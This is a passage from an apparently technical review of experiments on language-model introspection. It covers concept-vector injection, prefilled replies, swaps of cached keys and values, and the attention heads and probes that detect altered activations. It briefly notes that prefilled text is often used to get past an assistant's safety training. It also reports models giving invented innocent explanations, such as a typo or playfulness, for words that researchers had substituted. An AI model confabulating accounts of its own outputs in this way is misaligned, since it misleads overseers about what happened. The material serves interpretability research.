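In the main condition, Lindsey injects the concept vector for "bread" only at the tokens of the sentence. The vector comes from a model that was about to talk about bread, so it may resemble a plan to say the word. With the injection, the model more often claims that it meant to say "bread", and it makes up a reason why the sentence brought bread to mind. In one published example, it called its own explanation bizarre and backed away from the claim.

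The experimenter adds the vector while the model is processing the sentence, so every later position, including those of "bread" and of the question, can attend to the altered keys and values. Lindsey calls this injection retroactive, but no one goes back and edits a finished conversation.

Lindsey ran the test on 50 random pairs of sentence and word, at layers spread through the network and at five injection strengths. Claude Sonnet 4 judged from the first 20 tokens of each answer whether the model claimed the word. Lindsey counted a claim even if the model later took it back. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.1.

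| Injected concept | Where | Effect on disowning the word |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | the model usually disowns it |
| the word in the reply | the sentence | significantly less disowning, at some layers |
| a random other word | the sentence | a baseline, to show whether any disturbance would do |
| the word in the reply | the question after the reply | no similar reduction |

Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy the sentence during injection, in case the vector had overwritten the text. In a closely related experiment, Opus 4.1 could repeat a sentence word for word. When asked instead what word it thought of, it could name the concept injected at that sentence's tokens.

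Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions in disowning, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones. For each model, Lindsey reports the largest reduction at any layer and strength, compared with whichever baseline had less disowning. That choice of baseline makes the reductions smaller, but picking the best of many settings can exaggerate them. With 50 trials, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the smaller reductions could be noise.

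### Why the words cannot explain the change

The conversation is the same with and without the injection, so the measure $D$ from the planned-rhyme test applies here, with a claim of intent in place of the word "green". $D$ would be zero if the model used only the text. The experimenter supplied the reply, so the model samples nothing between the injection and its answer. The injection therefore influences the start of the answer through the cache, and this influence meets the internality criterion.

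However, the model may have backed away from its claim about "bread" in reaction to its own strange explanation. That would make the retraction output-mediated, even though the original claim was not.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the default answer, because "bread" has so little to do with a crooked painting that a model could disown the word from the text alone. The injection shows that a change in the cached states can outweigh that evidence.

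### Recomputing or looking back

Lindsey describes two strategies a model could use to decide whether it intended a reply. It could work out again from the text what it would have said, or it could consult the prediction it had already computed. Many intermediate strategies are possible, because later positions can attend to anything from a plain representation of the words to a nearly finished prediction.

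The injection result is evidence against the idea that the model recomputes from the plain words. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly over halfway up the network. By the reach rule, an injection there leaves the sentence's keys and values in the lower layers unchanged. A model that reconsidered the sentence using only those keys and values would still find "bread" unlikely and call it an accident.

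This result is weaker evidence that the model retrieves a stored prediction. When the model processes the question, its upper layers can also attend to the sentence's upper-layer keys and values, which contain the injected vector. The model could then compute again which word the sentence suggests, arrive at "bread", and accept the reply without using its earlier prediction.

A more direct test would target the position just before the reply, where the model forms its prediction of the first word. In Lindsey's experiment, the vector reaches that position only through attention to the sentence. Researchers could inject the vector only at that position, or keep the injection in the sentence and restore the normal state at that position. If whether the model disowned the word depended on the state there, the model would be using its prediction to judge the word.

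### A possible attention mechanism

Lindsey suggests that the model might check for agreement using "concordance heads", attention heads that respond when two representations match. The query would represent the word in the reply, and the key would represent the word the model had been going to say. If $h_w$ is the state that represents the reply and $h_b$ is the state just before it, a head in layer $\ell$ computes

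$$\text{score}=\left(W_Q^{\ell}\,h_w^{\ell-1}\right)\cdot\left(W_K^{\ell}\,h_b^{\ell-1}\right)$$

Training could shape the two matrices so that the score is high when the words agree. Suppose the head can attend either to this prediction or to one other position, whose score is always 1. If a mismatch scores 0 and a match scores 3, the share of attention on the prediction is

$$\frac{e^0}{e^0+e^1}\approx 27\%\ \text{for a mismatch},\qquad \frac{e^3}{e^3+e^1}\approx 88\%\ \text{for a match}$$

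(ignoring the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$). The head would then copy much more from that position after a match, and later layers could use the difference to produce either "I meant to say that" or "it was an accident". Lindsey proposes this as a hypothesis and did not look for such heads in the experiment.

Estimating temperature from surprise would require a similar comparison, repeated and averaged over many tokens. Here, the model has to check only one word, and the mismatch is large. Lindsey thinks such a check could be useful to models in general, because knowing whether a token was expected helps predict what comes next. It could also help a trained assistant notice prefilled text, which people often use to get around its safety training.

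### Swapping the cached question in Llama

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that other researchers have reproduced Lindsey's injected-thoughts test in open-weight models. In the closest follow-up on prefilled replies, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), Asvin G. and Lindsey directly replaced cached keys and values in Llama 3.1 70B instead of adding a vector.

They wrote eight pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens. One prompt in each pair left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other specified it, such as "Describe haggis". They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. The model had to respond to the prompt, analyse its response for signs of prefilling and end with a verdict.

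When they prefilled "Haggis is" after the open prompt, the model usually detected the prefill. They then replaced the keys and values of the user's prompt with those computed from "Describe haggis" and left the cached states of the reply unchanged. For the five topics where the model reliably detected short prefills, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterward it was below 0.01 for four of them and 0.16 for the fifth.

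They could also produce false alarms. They let the model choose its own food and write the whole answer, then swapped in the keys and values for the haggis prompt. When they made the swap at a suitable time, the model wrongly reported a prefill on all eight topics.

Either swap could still work when the researchers made it just before the model began its analysis. The model therefore makes at least part of the comparison when it produces its verdict, by attending back to the user's prompt, rather than relying only on a surprise signal it recorded while reading the reply. The researchers also split the swap's effect on the attention output into a part that lay along the model's representations of surprise and uncertainty and a part that did not. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, and the second reproduced the full effect.

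Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the cached prompt as storing what the model intended to talk about, but it also stores what the user asked. After the swap, the cache describes a request for haggis, so a reply about haggis looks normal and a reply about pizza looks as if someone else had written it. The model could reach both verdicts by comparing the reply with the apparent request, without consulting any intention.

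The model also writes its analysis before giving the verdict. The earlier text stays the same, so the swap must act through the cache at first, but the verdict can then depend on the analysis the model has just written. Lindsey's question to Claude has less of this problem, because the first few words of Claude's reply usually settle the answer.

### Could the word merely seem to fit?

Lindsey's own experiment has a milder form of the same problem. The injection affects the sentence that the reply responds to, so it may make that sentence seem partly about bread. The model could then claim "bread" as its own word because the sentence would reasonably bring it to mind. The model's made-up reasons are consistent with this, since they explain how the sentence led to the word.

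The controls don't exclude this explanation. Neither a vector for an unrelated word nor one added to the later question would make "bread" seem more fitting. The copying check shows that the model can still read the words, but a model could repeat a sentence exactly while misrepresenting its meaning. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads may retrieve the text and others the injected thought.

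Researchers could test this by using the same injection but asking the model whether most people would think of "bread" after reading the sentence. If the injection raised the rate of "yes" answers as much for this question as for the original one, the model would probably be judging how well the word fits. If it mainly changed the answer about the model's own intent, the explanation based on fit would be much weaker.

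Under either explanation, the injection influences the answer through the cache, so the experiment still refutes the token-only view. The explanations differ on whether the answer reports what the model had been about to output or only how the model interprets the sentence when the question arrives.

### Is a prediction an intention?

Lindsey uses the word "intentions", in quotation marks, because during its own turn a model's next token comes from its predictions, so they determine what it writes. When the model processes a user's message, it makes the same kind of prediction, but about what somebody else will write.

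People usually mean more by an intention than a prediction of this kind. Someone who intends to say a word has settled on it, whereas a model may give 30% to one word and 5% to each of several others. If sampling picks one of the 5% words, the model has produced that word itself, but it might still call the word an accident after comparing it with its prediction. That would reasonably describe the random draw, but it would not be evidence that someone else chose the word.

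The Llama experiments provide some evidence of a more settled choice. When Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each open prompt, the chat-trained model kept to fewer topics than the base model, which lacks that training. When they prefilled the start of an answer on a different topic, the chat-trained model was less certain about its later words than when the same opening followed a prompt asking for that topic. A choice of topic that affects hundreds of later tokens is closer to a plan, like the choice of "rabbit" in the couplet. Lindsey's one-word replies have no later words for a plan to guide.

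When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 what word the sentence brought to mind and let it answer freely, the model was best at naming the injected concept if the injection came about two thirds of the way up its layers. When Lindsey prefilled the reply to the same prompt, injection at that layer did not make the model claim the prefilled word. This is another reason for caution, because the model could be disposed to say "bread" and still disown "bread" when someone else supplied it.

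Lindsey takes the difference in layers as a sign that separate mechanisms produce the two behaviours. The reach rule suggests why the mechanism for claiming a word might need a state from an earlier layer. To name a concept, the model must copy it forward and say it. To judge the reply, the model must also compare the concept with the word and reach a verdict, and an injection at a late layer leaves fewer layers for this.

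Singh and colleagues raise a more general objection to treating such reports as introspection. They describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a state exceeds a certain size. The rule could detect interventions reliably without representing anything about the state as such. A concordance head could likewise produce "I meant to say that" from a match between two vectors, even if nothing in the model represented that it had an intention. Answering Lindsey's question does require more than repeating the injected concept, because the model has to turn "bread" into a yes or no. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence that the model represents its own state, but says the experiments do not demonstrate it directly.

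### Recognising foreign text without an injection

Both answers Lindsey offers the model imply that the reply was its own, since a speaker produces even an accidental word. "It was an accident" is therefore only partly right, because the experimenter chose the word on purpose. When the injection makes the model claim the word, its answer reflects its altered state more closely but is less accurate about who chose the word.

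In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected low-stakes questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it prefers indie or blockbuster games, and inserted text that argued for the option it normally rejected. They then asked the model directly whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, allowing only the answers "me" and "not me". Claude Opus 4.5 detected the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where they put the text, and never disowned its own text. With the most helpful prompt, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

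These figures don't show that the model used its cache, because the text contained clues that a careful reader who knew how Opus 4.5 writes could also use. Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in writing style affected detection more than a mismatch with the model's preferences. In coding transcripts, their software had accidentally added hidden formatting tags to another model's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it had not written the text, and detection rates changed substantially when the researchers removed them.

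In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open-weight models Lindsey's exact question. On average, the models said they had intended 25.3% of the prefilled replies. Only models with at least 8 billion parameters showed a clear difference between how often they claimed prefilled replies and how often they claimed natural ones.

Models seldom identify tampering unprompted. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models by replacing every "the" in their answers with an odd word, such as "canoe", as they wrote. Depending on the model, they remarked on the odd word in 1% to 46% of answers, but they stated that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of all answers. In every model, the tokens after a replacement were more surprising on average than those in a normal answer. Cetoli takes this to mean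 that the models register the interference internally. But a stray "canoe" makes the next tokens harder to predict whoever put it there, so the added surprise doesn't show that the model detected a mismatch with its own prediction.

The models that did comment usually gave an innocent explanation. One blamed a typo in the user's question, and another said it had been trying to be playful. A third, which had apparently added "Rowboat" after giving the number of days in a week, apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!"

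## Reporting a concept planted earlier and then removed

A model that denies having intended a prefilled word may only be responding to how badly the word fits the conversation. Asking the model whether someone has altered its activations avoids this problem, because the text contains no evidence either way. Lindsey's injected-thoughts test uses this question, but the injection originally continued while the model answered. Later researchers stopped the injection before the answer began.

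### The injected-thoughts test

The user announces that half the trials will include an injected "thought", then asks the model whether it detects one and what the thought is about. Lindsey counts a trial as a success if the reply is coherent and the model claims to detect a thought before correctly naming the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 reached its best success rate, about 20%, when the concept's vector was added about two thirds of the way through the network.

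Lindsey also tested more mundane explanations. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. To test whether the model claimed detections only as an excuse to talk about the injected concept, Lindsey used another version of the prompt that let it discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of injections. Random vectors were much harder to detect than concept vectors. Opus 4.1 noticed 9 out of 100 at about four times the strength used for concepts.

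The injection begins at the newline before the question and lasts until the end of the reply. At each position $t$ in that span, the experimenter changes the residual stream at the chosen layer:

$$h_t^{\ell}\leftarrow h_t^{\ell}+\alpha\,v_c$$

where $v_c$ is the concept vector and $\alpha$ is the strength. Because the span includes the position that produces the first word of the answer, the state the model reports may be a present one, and in that case a success is no evidence of access to the past.

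### Injecting only while the model fills the cache

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed this ambiguity in an experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. To make a vector for cats, they compared the model's activations on prompts such as "Please talk about cats" and "Please talk about anything", and took the main direction in which the two sets differed. The experiment then has four steps:

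1. The researchers add the vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model computes the cache for the first user message and a fixed reply, which is just a pair of braces.
2. They stop adding the vector and keep the cache.
3. The model processes a second user message, which asks whether it detects an injected thought in its previous message, followed by the supplied opening of an answer, "The answer is".
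4. They read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.

A comparison run uses the same text without the injection. The model samples nothing in either run, so the token route cannot carry information about the injection. The states computed in step 3 can differ between the runs only because attention reads different keys and values from the first turn. The difference between the runs in the probability of "yes" is therefore the measure $D$ from the planned-rhyme test, with "yes" in place of "green".

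With this prompt alone, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so $D$ was almost zero. The researchers then added a document to the first message that explained how keys and values carry information between positions and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" was then 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Both figures are averages over nine concepts and ten versions of each concept's vector.

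### What the document does

vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier blog post on the same experiment, suggests that the content of the document matters. With a "cat" injection, the probability of "yes" was 53% with the document but only 4% with meaningless filler of the same length. When the prompt included the document but gave the wrong location for the injection, the figure fell to 22%.

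The document may help for some reason other than teaching the model how to use its cache. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of question and document, and scored each by averaging the rate of correct "yes" answers and the rate of correct "no" answers, so chance is 50%. The original question with the document scored 70%. A vaguer question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" at the moment, scored 68% with no document and 84% with the filler. The researchers acknowledge that a model could answer this vaguer question from the concept itself, without noticing any tampering. In other runs, they falsely told the model that they had retrained its weights to favour a concept. It detected the injection about as well as when they described it correctly, so it apparently could not tell what kind of change they had made.

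In Llama 3.3 70B, the document had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because Llama gave "yes" a 97% probability when there was no injection. These figures imply that "yes" had a probability of about 73% when there was an injection, so a real injection made Llama less likely to report one. In Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy with the document was 88.6%, but several unrelated documents worked just as well. The document seems to change how readily each model says "yes", which helps only some models tell whether there was an injection.

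### Noise and unrelated questions

An injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To test for this, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the procedure with other questions, and with random noise in place of the concept vector.

| What the model is asked | What the researchers inject | Change in the probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| whether it detects an injected thought (with the document) | a concept | +39.1 percentage points |
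| whether it detects an injected thought | noise of the same size | close to zero |
| factual questions with clear answers | a concept | less than 0.2 points |
| questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza | a concept | at most 8.0 points |
| questions that many people get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids | a concept | up to 25.8 points |

The first four rows support the view that the model responds to the injection specifically. The last row complicates this view because, for some prompts, the injection changed the answers to these confusing questions more than it changed the answer about injected thoughts. A disturbance can apparently change an answer in which the model has low confidence, and the model may have low confidence in its answer to a question about its own activations. Part of the 39.1 points could come from this effect.

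The problem may be worse in smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compares the two kinds of question in Llama 3.1 8B, across eight layers and five injection strengths. Stronger injections made the model more likely to answer "yes" in general, but did not make it more sensitive to the question about injected thoughts.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives a separate argument that a simple push toward "yes" cannot fully explain detection. If detection depended only on how far a vector points along one direction $d$ that favours "yes", then whenever adding $v$ pushed the model toward "yes", adding $-v$ would push it toward "no", because $(-v)\cdot d=-(v\cdot d)$. The paper reports tests of this prediction on Gemma 3 27B, using the difference between two concept vectors as $v$. Among pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both $v$ and $-v$ triggered a detection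 in 23.3% of cases. A push toward "yes" may contribute to detection but cannot explain these pairs.

### Measuring which concept the model identifies

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, plus "no injection", and asked for the number of the injected one. They shuffled the list between trials. They then measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the concept the model named:

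$$I=H(\text{named})-H(\text{named}\mid\text{injected})$$

$H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, so $I$ measures how much knowing the injected concept reduces uncertainty about the answer. A model that always identified the injected concept among nine equally common ones would score $\log_2 9\approx3.17$ bits. One that could only narrow it to the right group of three would score $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits.

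With the original question, the score was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it, and the best of the 24 combinations reached 1.66. Random noise could not produce such scores, because the answers have to vary with the concept. But a model that makes consistent mistakes also scores well on this measure. In the 1.05-bit condition, the model gave the right number a 99.7% probability when the injected concept was "programming" and 95.6% when it was "truth", but only 0.4% for "cats" and 0.2% for "bread". It also tended to choose "programming" and "truth" when the researchers had injected something else, and these two answers received 75% of the total probability. On average, the right concept received about 30%, compared with 11% by chance.

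The low score for cats is surprising, because in the blog post's experiment the same model gave "yes" a 53% probability after a cat injection. Conversely, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that identification was best under a prompt where detection was no better than chance. Across all 24 prompts, detection and identification tended to rise together in this model, but not in the two larger ones.

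An injected concept can also persist in the cache and influence the model without the model recognising it as injected. It might, for instance, make one item on the list more prominent. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) reports a session in which a model processed the same transcript with and without steering. Its preference for one option was 1.75 nats stronger with the steered cache, which multiplies the odds by almost six. Lederman and Mahowald, two researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, object that this kind of influence, without recognition, could explain the identification results, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the objection. Their evidence therefore shows that information about the concept reaches the answer through the cache, but not that the model represents the concept as something that happened to it.

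### Reading the answer layer by layer

The identification scores come from layer 62 of Qwen's 64 layers, not from the final output. To read an intermediate layer, the researchers used the logit lens, introduced in 2020 by a pseudonymous writer called nostalgebraist. Because all layers add to the same residual stream, the lens can skip the remaining layers and apply the model's final normalisation and readout matrix to the vector after any layer:

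$$z^{\ell}=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(h_t^{\ell}\right),\qquad p^{\ell}(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v^{\ell})}{\sum_u\exp(z_u^{\ell})}$$

After the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual prediction at temperature 1. At earlier layers, it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Suppose only "yes" and "no" matter, and their logits at some layer are 4 and 1. The lens then gives "yes" a probability of 95%. If the remaining layers raise the logit for "no" to 6 and leave "yes" at 4, the probability of "yes" in the model's output is only 12%.

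Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen. The runs with and without an injection began to differ around layer 48, several layers above the highest layer they had altered. By about layer 60, the probability of "yes" in the injected runs was close to 100%, but it fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The signal that identified the concept also faded there, and both larger models showed the same late decline.

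A high lens reading in the middle layers doesn't by itself show that a model has detected something. No one trained those layers to be read this way, and the lens can turn a state with a different function into a plausible word. vgel.me notes that "yes" also rose in the upper layers without an injection, though less than with one. The difference between the two runs is therefore more informative than how high "yes" rose in either.

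One explanation for the late decline is that training has taught models to deny having inner states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides some support for this. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma 3 27B's activations, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. But training also helps models detect injections. Before chat training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, could first tell trials with an injection from trials without one after it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

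### Detection without identification

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran Lindsey's test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. In their first experiment, as in Lindsey's, the injection continued through the reply. Up to 53.9% of Qwen's coherent replies reported an injection, depending on the layer, but at most 13.9% named the right concept. For Llama, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

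Of the 4,733 wrong concepts Qwen named, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple." "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection does not depend on the content of the injection. In their account, the models detect an anomaly and then produce a likely word. This fits Qwen, which gives "apple" a 97% probability when simply asked to name a word. Llama gives it only 0.01%, so its frequent "apple" answers remain unexplained.

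They also argue that if the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses would be related to it, and those guesses were not. The grading weakens this argument because the grader was told to accept any related word as correct, such as "weather" when the concept was "lightning", so near misses were not counted as wrong guesses.

The third experiment, run only on Qwen, isolates the cache route. The injection stopped at the last token of the user's turn, so Qwen produced its whole reply without it. Detection rates stayed the same or fell only slightly compared with continuing the injection. Stopping it made Qwen mention the injected concept much less often when the injection was at layers 50 to 90, but made no significant difference at layers 20 to 40.

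So the altered keys and values are enough for Qwen to report an injection, but naming the concept often also requires a vector that keeps steering the model toward the word while it writes. The reach rule may explain why the injection layer matters. An injection at a high layer alters the keys and values only in the few layers above it. Once the injection stops, later positions can access the altered keys and values only in those layers, which leaves little computation to turn that information into a word.

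Two other experiments separate detection from identification. In one, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's supplied reply, "Ok.", with the injected concept's name, such as "Bread." This improved identification more than detection at every layer they tested. The other experiment timed Qwen's answers under continued injection. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 words when it was at layer 35. By then the model has written enough that its own words may have helped it reach the answer, so identification would depend partly on the model's output even where detection did not.

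*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports an even wider gap in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. The model detected 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones, with no false alarms, but named the concept in 3.3% of trials. It produced the name more often, in 8.7% of trials, under a prompt that measured the effect of steering alone. Gemma 3 27B was an exception, because asking it about its thoughts made it more likely to name the right concept.

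### A withdrawn argument for direct access

An earlier version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper argued that some of Qwen's reports came from direct access. For comparison, the researchers steered Qwen while it read a transcript of another model taking the injection test and judged whether someone had injected a thought into that model. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, so any "yes" had to be a side effect of the steering. When steered at some early layers, Qwen reported injections much more often in itself than in the other model, which suggested that its reports about itself were more than a side effect.

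In the latest version, Lederman and Mahowald explain why they lost confidence in this argument. The prompt about the other model was longer than the original. When they wrote an equally long prompt that presented the transcript as Qwen's own, Qwen's reports about itself became rare too. With a short prompt about another model, Qwen's reports about that model became much more common, though often still significantly rarer than its reports about itself. They accept that the remaining gap offers some support for direct access, but think the results depend too much on wording to be reliable.

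Other controls show how much the prompt can contribute to a "yes" answer. At layer 30 and the highest strength, steering made Qwen report the feeling of having hands in 29% of coherent replies. When the prompt asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, Qwen said yes in 16.3% of them. At the same settings, it claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims.

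Lederman and Mahowald contrast direct access with inference, but the question about the cache is whether the report has to depend on text the model has produced. A model could infer from altered keys and values that something is wrong without using any text it has produced. The revision therefore weakens the case that Qwen observes its state without inference, but does not change the result of the third experiment.

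### Altered activations or an odd input?

In Lindsey's test, "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A model could therefore answer correctly by detecting that its state is unusual, without any notion that someone altered it. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a condition they call "gaslight", which leaves the activations alone but uses an odd prompt. The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

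When the only choices were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and many detections. They also often classified the gaslight trials as injected thoughts. When the researchers added text manipulation as a third choice, Llama scored close to chance and leaned heavily toward reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also largely passed the two-way test and failed the three-way one.

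Qwen2.5-72B hardly ever reported anything. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found weak detection in that model, at 55%, when the prompt contained no document, but detection rose to 79% to 94% when the prompt included any of their documents. A model's failure under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

When Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok." with an unrelated word such as "Bread." and injected nothing, neither model reported an injection. The gaslight instruction is much more forceful and may put the model in a state similar to the one an injection produces. In both cases the concept becomes prominent, and the model would have to track where it came from.

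This critique bears more on what the reports are about than on which route they use. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the text is the same in both runs, so even a crude sense that something is unusual has to come from the cached keys and values. The result meets the internality criterion but not Lindsey's further requirement that the model represent the fact about its own state before putting it into words. Singh and colleagues argue that even a model that passed the three-way test might not meet this requirement, because it could have learned to recognise the signature of each kind of manipulation.

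### Attention heads that read the altered cache

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the detection of injected concepts in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of features. "Gate" features promote the default answer, "no". "Evidence carrier" features, in the layers soon after the injection, respond to altered activations and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but they all act on the same set of gates. This would explain how a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept, because a suppressed gate contains no information about which carrier suppressed it.

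In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved. They used a task that is less affected by a general tendency to answer "yes". The prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of them, or at none, and the model has to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer. The injection comes before the answer, so it can affect the answer only through the cache.

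| Model | Correct position when there was an injection | Correct "none" when there was not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.9% | 87.8% |

The accuracies in the table are averages over six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, and injecting random vectors of the same size gave accuracy below that. When the researchers printed the concept's name at a position and injected nothing, the models seldom picked that position. The researchers used the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the accuracies are higher than they would be for concepts in general.

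In each model, 32 heads in the middle layers, which Zou and colleagues call gate heads, affected whether the model reported a position at all. One or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, helped determine which position it reported. To separate the two roles, they took a run with no injection and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads kept their normal outputs, the models often answered "none" even though the router heads' outputs contained information about the position.

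The router heads attended mainly to the position just after the altered word, rather than to the word itself. The activations there apparently contained some information copied from the injection, and the model based its answer on that copy. This is one of many paths by which an earlier state can affect a later one.

Zou and colleagues also examined how the gate heads read the cache. An injection can change a head's attention score for an earlier position $s$ in two ways, through that position's key and through the query at the answering position:

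$$\Delta(q\cdot k_s)=q'\cdot\Delta k_s+\Delta q\cdot k_s$$

where $q'$ is the query in the injected run. Removing the first term, which depends on the altered key, reduced accuracy more than removing the second did. A similar comparison for the head's output gave the same result for the altered values. This is more specific evidence than a change in the final answer, because it connects the report to particular heads reading altered entries in the cache.

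Their analysis also suggests why models miss some concepts. Concepts that the models located well changed the keys only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as concepts they located badly. But those changes were better aligned with the heads' queries, so the queries picked up 1.20 to 1.80 times as much of them. Whether a model reports a change depends partly on whether its heads are set up to read that kind of change, so much of what the cache holds could go unreported.

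Zou and colleagues consider anomaly detection compatible with introspective access. They count detecting a change inside the network as introspective access if the model's report depends on the change, the model reaches its answer internally, and the report isn't a direct translation of the changed state. Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard, so the two groups can agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether it counts as introspective access.

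### How easily a simple classifier finds the change

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) studied how hard it is to locate an injection. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a vector into one, and asked the model which sentence had changed. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the altered sentence from the model's residual stream at the position where it answers. OLMo's developers have released versions from throughout its training, so the researchers could track how well the model and the probe each located the injection as training progressed.

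| Version of the model | Injection layer | Probe correct | Model's answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| after 8.4 billion training tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, a simple classifier, or probe, could already read the information at the answering position, but the model could not yet report it. Even before any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. In separate tests on networks with random weights, a probe could still locate a strong injection better than chance after another 256 tokens of text. When the researchers blocked later positions from attending to the altered sentence, the disturbance disappeared completely from those positions, which confirms that it had travelled through the keys and values.

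Untrained networks do not introspect, but they still pass the trace along because attention copies part of whatever is in the cache. Training then teaches the model to turn the trace into an answer. A model that names the right sentence may have learned to read one conspicuous signal without gaining any broader ability to inspect its computation. Rubin and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the same signal as their probe. The probe also learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model had none.

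The injected vectors were also four times as long as a typical residual stream vector. This may be why OLMo could often locate random vectors, which Zou and colleagues' models could not. With injections at layer 6, the released base model correctly located 32.6% of random vectors and 42.8% of concept vectors.

### An altered cache and an ordinary one

An injection breaks the normal match between the text and the cache, so the experiments can show that a report depends on cached states and not on the words alone. But a model that detects this mismatch may have nothing to detect in normal use. The 39.1-point change shows that Qwen can use cached states to answer a question about its past states, but not how often its ordinary self-reports rely on them. A model that works everything out again from the words would usually give the same answers.

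The prompts are also unusual because they include a warning that someone may have altered the model's activations and a request to check. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies showed signs that the model had recognised the concept. Lindsey points out that injections don't occur during training, so whatever mechanism detects them must have developed for some other purpose, which nobody has yet established.

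Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tried a less artificial change. They had a second version of Qwen compute the cache for the first turn, then gave that cache to the original model. Further training on insecure code had made the second version misbehave in many other ways. A working model had computed the states in this cache from the text, much like the states left over when a developer updates a model in the middle of a conversation. The probability that the original model reported a change rose by an average of only 0.8 points, compared with 11.9 points on questions with no clear answer. The researchers describe the experiment as exploratory, and the difference between the two versions may have been too small or too diffuse to detect.

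Researchers could measure how much ordinary reports rely on the cache by removing information from a normal cache instead of adding something foreign. For example, they could ask a model which rhyme it had been planning and block its attention to the upper-layer keys and values of the earlier text. The lower layers would stay intact, so the model could still access the words. If its answers became less accurate than its answers to equally hard questions about the text, that would mean it normally relies on states it stored while writing.

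## Keeping a summary's cache after its source is gone

Long chains of reasoning use a lot of memory, so some systems delete older text and keep only a summary of it. A system can rebuild the original cached states from the complete conversation but not from the summary alone, because the model computed the summary's keys and values while it could still attend to the deleted text.

### Reasoning in blocks

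A method from Microsoft Research deletes text in this way while a model is still working on a problem. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. In the training data, blocks average about 1,150 tokens and summaries 194. The model can attend to a block while writing its summary. The system then removes the block's keys and values from the cache but keeps those of the summary. From then on, the model can attend only to the question, the summaries so far and the block it is writing.

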